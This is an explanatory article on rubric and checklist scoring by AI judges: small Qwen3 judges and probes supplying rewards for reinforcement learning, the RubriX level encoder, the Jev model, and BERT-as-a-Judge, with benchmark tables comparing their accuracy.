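| Uses only words that a ten-year-old knows | 1 | Yes | 0.85 |
| Compares the process with something familiar | 1 | No | 0.10 |

The three yes answers account for 7 of the 8 weight points, so *R* is 0.875. That is 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 87.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. These weights allow nine different totals, so the result is finer than a converted five-point score. The user can also see which failed check lowered the score.

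Replacing *z* with the probabilities gives an *R* of 0.8125, or 4.25 and 81.25 on the two scales. This score is even finer-grained, but like any probability-weighted score, it reflects the judge's uncertainty as well as the quality of the response.

The judge still has to handle yes/no questions well, and the smaller Prometheus 2 model did not. But the judge only has to get this one format right, whatever scale the user chooses.

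### Very small judges for reinforcement learning

Checklists are useful in reinforcement learning, where a judge's scores are the reward for training another model. The judge may have to check thousands of answers against several criteria each, so its cost matters. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters could do this checking.

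The two RubriX test sets use GPT-4o's yes/no verdicts as the standard. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions with four answers each. Every question has two mandatory criteria with a weight of 3 and four softer ones with a weight of 1. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions with two answers each and between 6 and 11 criteria per question.

The researchers obtained verdicts from each model in three ways. In the first, the model wrote its verdict as a 1 or a 0. In the second, a program read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and computed:

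probability of yes = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Constrained decoding does the same rescaling when a schema permits only those two words. The third method used a probe, a small classifier that turns the numbers in one of the language model's layers at the last token into a probability. The language model processes the prompt but writes nothing, and training adjusts only the probe.

The table shows weighted accuracy on PointRubric and macro-F1 on the science questions. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on the criteria an answer meets and the criteria it doesn't, so a judge that accepts everything scores low.

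| Model | PointRubric: written / probabilities / probe | Science: written / probabilities / probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 / 0.582 / 0.802 | 0.413 / 0.433 / 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 / 0.766 / 0.875 | 0.443 / 0.449 / 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 / 0.893 / 0.913 | 0.496 / 0.738 / 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 / 0.907 / 0.914 | 0.609 / 0.756 / 0.864 |

The probe did best in every case, and it helped the two smallest models most. The 1.7-billion-parameter model evidently computes much of the information it needs to judge a criterion, but its written verdicts don't reflect that information. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, while the other two methods had no training.

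When the small model's written verdicts were wrong, they were usually too lenient. In 33.7% of all decisions on the science questions, the model accepted a criterion that GPT-4o rejected, and in 4.2% it rejected one that GPT-4o accepted. For example, one question asked which process releases most of the energy in stars, and the answer was "Conversion of hydrogen into helium via nuclear fusion." One criterion required an explanation that fusion turns mass into energy. The answer doesn't mention mass, but the written verdict accepted it, while the probe rejected it. The probe's errors were more balanced, with 6.7% of decisions too lenient and 9.0% too strict.

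Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to write verdicts. On PointRubric, this raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written accuracy from 0.518 to 0.902 but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.888 to 0.846. The larger model may have lost accuracy because the format changed between training, when the models saw the whole rubric and wrote a list of verdicts, and testing, when they saw one criterion at a time. The study also includes Rubric-RM, an evaluator built to choose between two responses. Its verdicts were readable for only 40% to 73% of pairs.

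### The judge as a source of rewards

The researchers then used several of these judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions. The model wrote four answers to each question, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. GPT-4o graded the results on 100 new questions.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Final score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.643 |
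| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.594 |

The small probe scored higher than the large model's written verdicts, but the difference could be chance because their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the written verdicts). The difference in judging time is clearer, at 25 hours for the written verdicts and 2.3 hours for the probe. Total training time fell less, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because judging was only part of the work.

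The 8-billion-parameter probe was the most accurate on fixed answers but produced the weakest of these trained models. In eight groups of answers sampled late in training, it gave every answer a reward above 0.95. When all four answers in a group get nearly the same reward, training has almost nothing to reinforce. The small probe's rewards averaged 0.91 in its own sample, far above the 0.643 that GPT-4o later gave the trained model, though on different questions. The small probe, too, had probably come to overrate the answers that training produced.

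A probe doesn't need an instruction about the scale, but its accuracy still depends on how closely the material resembles its training data. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other models to the science test, the small probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. In a separate experiment on medical questions, a probe trained on science scored 0.718 and one trained on medicine scored 0.782.

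### Qualities that don't split into checks

A weighted sum scores each criterion independently of the others. One science question gives the most probable speed of gas molecules and asks for the mean time between collisions. The graded answer used the right formula but did not convert that speed to an average speed, so its result was about 13% too high. It failed the criterion about the conversion, passed the other six and scored 0.773, which is 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A teacher might give a much lower score because the final number is wrong.

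In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues suggested marking some checks as binding, which would let the program cap the score when one fails. But the user has to foresee every check that should cap the score. No list of rules captures whether a story is moving, because the same detail may help one story and spoil another.

Some judgments also remain vague after being split into yes/no questions. A human annotator who checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on PointRubric agreed with 90.9% of them by weight, and most disagreements were about softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity. To answer a yes/no question about clarity, a judge must still decide how clear is clear enough, which a five-level rubric would at least have described.

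Turning a rubric into a checklist can also remove requirements. For PointRubric, GPT-4o rewrote longer rubrics as six criteria each. In 3 of the 50 cases that Xie and colleagues checked, it dropped something important. For instance, a rubric for a browser game modelled on Rocket League no longer required the game's core mechanics. A judge could follow that checklist perfectly and still give full marks to a game without them.

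### How RubriX reads a rubric

*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) keeps the levels of an ordinary rubric. It uses Qwen3-8B as an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it.

The encoder first reads the conversation, the response and the criterion together, and RubriX takes the model's internal numbers at the last token. It then does the same for each level description on its own. Two small networks, one for the response and one for the descriptions, shorten each list to 512 numbers. RubriX compares the response's list with each description's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. With *c* for that similarity and K for the number of levels:

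probability of level k = exp(100 × cₖ) / (exp(100 × c₁) + … + exp(100 × c_K))

The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. The invented example below starts with three levels and then adds a fourth.

| Level description | Similarity | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child would understand none of it | 0.30 | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| A child would understand a few words | 0.31 | – | 8.7% |
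| A child would understand the main idea | 0.33 | 70.5% | 64.4% |
| A child would understand all of it | 0.32 | 25.9% | 23.7% |

The user gives RubriX three or four descriptions, one for each level of the scale, and the formula returns a probability for each. RubriX is given no instruction to score from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 4, and it cannot return an unreadable or off-scale verdict. A program can assign any numbers to the levels afterwards.

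This design depends on the descriptions. A user who wants a score out of 10 has to write ten of them. Each must make sense alone because the encoder processes it separately, so a description like "slightly better than the level below" would be useless.

Separate encoding also saves time. RubriX can store the numbers for each level and reuse them for every response, so a judgment took about 28 milliseconds even with a hundred long descriptions. Qwen3-8B, used as an ordinary judge, had to process the rubric again each time and took 1.2 seconds with 20 descriptions of that length. The first judgment with a new rubric doesn't benefit from this saving.

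### How RubriX learned its levels

The training set has 34,261 examples with 2,284 criteria. About two-thirds come from the Feedback Collection, the five-level data used to train the first Prometheus. Most of the rest have between two and five levels. The researchers allowed at most 25 examples per criterion from public sources, so a few common criteria would not dominate.

The loss has two parts. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct level. That part treats all wrong levels alike, so the researchers added the ranked probability score, which penalises distant mistakes more. With *Pₖ* for the predicted probability that the level is *k* or lower, and *Yₖ* equal to 1 if the correct level is *k* or lower and 0 otherwise:

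ranked probability score = Σ (Pₖ − Yₖ)² / (K − 1), summed over k from 1 to K − 1

Suppose there are five levels and the third is correct. Putting all the probability on the fourth level gives a score of 0.25, and putting it all on the fifth gives 0.5. During training, the program keeps adjusting the weight of this part so that both parts contribute about equally.

Training adjusted the two small networks and a set of LoRA weights added to the encoder. It took 2.8 hours on one processor.

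Unlike the Prometheus training prompts, RubriX's training examples vary in their set of levels, and every description enters the formula for the loss.

### Familiar and unfamiliar rubrics

Paramasivam and Rajkumar compared RubriX with a prompted Qwen3-8B judge and with Jev, a proprietary model from TypeSafe AI. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev generates no text and returns only answers of predefined types, each with a probability. In *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, Copes (2026) lists three types of question: yes/no, a choice among options, and a score on a scale that the user describes. A score question can have at most ten levels. As an example of a yes/no question, Ibryam (2026) asks Jev in *Jev and LLMs* whether the text "Hello, world!" is a greeting, and shows a probability of 0.97 as a typical result.

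On 6,749 judgments whose criteria and descriptions were not in its training data, RubriX chose the correct level 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Jev and 49.8% for Qwen3-8B. It was within one level 97.6% of the time. But the rubrics come from the same sources as the training data, and almost three-quarters of the judgments come from the Feedback Collection, so this is an in-domain test with new criteria, much like the one on which Prometheus beat GPT-4.

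RubriX did less well on eight sets of human judgments. Jev was more accurate on six of them, by 1.7 to 14.1 points. The table, which merges some of the sets, shows how well each judge ranked responses to the same request, measured by Spearman's rank correlation with human scores.

| Test | RubriX | Qwen3-8B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.541 |
| Factual support for summaries (QAGS) | 0.620 | 0.616 | 0.684 |
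| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.601 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 0.320 | 0.273 | 0.441 |
| Varied tasks, each with its own rubric (BiGGen) | 0.434 | 0.527 | 0.526 |
| Legal answers (JudgmentBench) | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.068 |

Qwen3-8B is a better comparison than Jev for measuring the effect of training, because RubriX started from Qwen3-8B and Jev is a different model. RubriX ranked responses better than Qwen3-8B on three of the tests and about equally well on QAGS. It did clearly worse on BiGGen, and none of the judges could rank the legal answers. Training raised accuracy on familiar rubrics by about 26 points, but it brought smaller gains on most unfamiliar rubrics and a loss on one.

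Paramasivam and Rajkumar conclude that a general-purpose judge is stronger on unfamiliar rubric styles, but the unfamiliar tests differed from the familiar ones in more than style. People had graded the unfamiliar sets, while language models had produced most of the familiar data. Several of the unfamiliar tests also had no level descriptions, so the researchers wrote short generic ones, which give RubriX little to compare a response with. Both sets where Jev led by more than ten points used these generic descriptions. The separate encoding may also hurt, because RubriX never processes a response and a level description together and so can't compare them in detail.

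With RubriX, the main limitation is now the rubric's style rather than its scale. RubriX always keeps to the number of levels in the rubric, but it judges best when the rubric resembles those it was trained on. Even its success with different scales is partly inferred from its design, because none of the accuracy tests used more than five levels and the researchers didn't score the same responses on two scales. The test with a hundred levels used dummy text and measured only speed. Unlike Prometheus, RubriX also can't explain its verdicts. Its dependence on familiar styles is easier to fix, however, because a user with labelled examples in a new style can retrain it in a few hours.

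### BERT-as-a-Judge: one question only

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder with 210 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as RubriX. The encoder takes a question, an answer and a reference answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Its scale and criterion can't be adjusted. Like the DeBERTa classifier that Huang and colleagues trained in 2024, it is limited to fixed verdicts.

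The encoder's training set contains about a million answers from 36 open models, which a larger open model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, had marked as correct or incorrect. People agreed with such marks in 97.5% of 3,212 cases. The table shows how often the encoder matched the marks, compared with a program that looks for the words "Final answer:" and checks what follows.

| Kind of question | Search program | BERT-as-a-Judge |
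|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

The encoder did about as well as general-purpose judges with 12 and 14 billion parameters, though it may have had a small advantage because Nemotron supplied both its training labels and the test labels. It was also accurate on question sets it hadn't been trained on, such as TruthfulQA (98.6%). Accuracy fell somewhat when the answers were written in a different style from those in training. An encoder trained on answers ending in "Final answer:" matched 84.3% of the labels for free-form answers about passages, while one trained on free-form answers matched 91.6%.

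JudgeLM did very badly. The researchers counted any score above 5 out of 10 as a verdict of "correct". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 26.7% of the time. The models being judged had solved about 73.6% of the problems, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 26.4% of the time. JudgeLM apparently gave almost every answer a 5 or less, and a lower cut-off might have made more of its verdicts correct.

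BERT-as-a-Judge never produces an unreadable verdict, and it takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop without a graphics processor. Its accuracy hardly changes when the user moves the cut-off for "correct" away from 50%, so the cut-off needs little tuning.

The encoder's input also has no place for a criterion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues want a judge to treat "2.00" and "2$" as the same answer, which is sensible when checking arithmetic. But a teacher can't specify that a missing currency sign should lose marks, or that an explanation should be judged on whether a ten-year-old would understand it. The encoder also can't judge without a reference answer. Adding a new kind of judgment means labelling new examples and training again. For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, 100,000 examples and two hours of processor time were enough.
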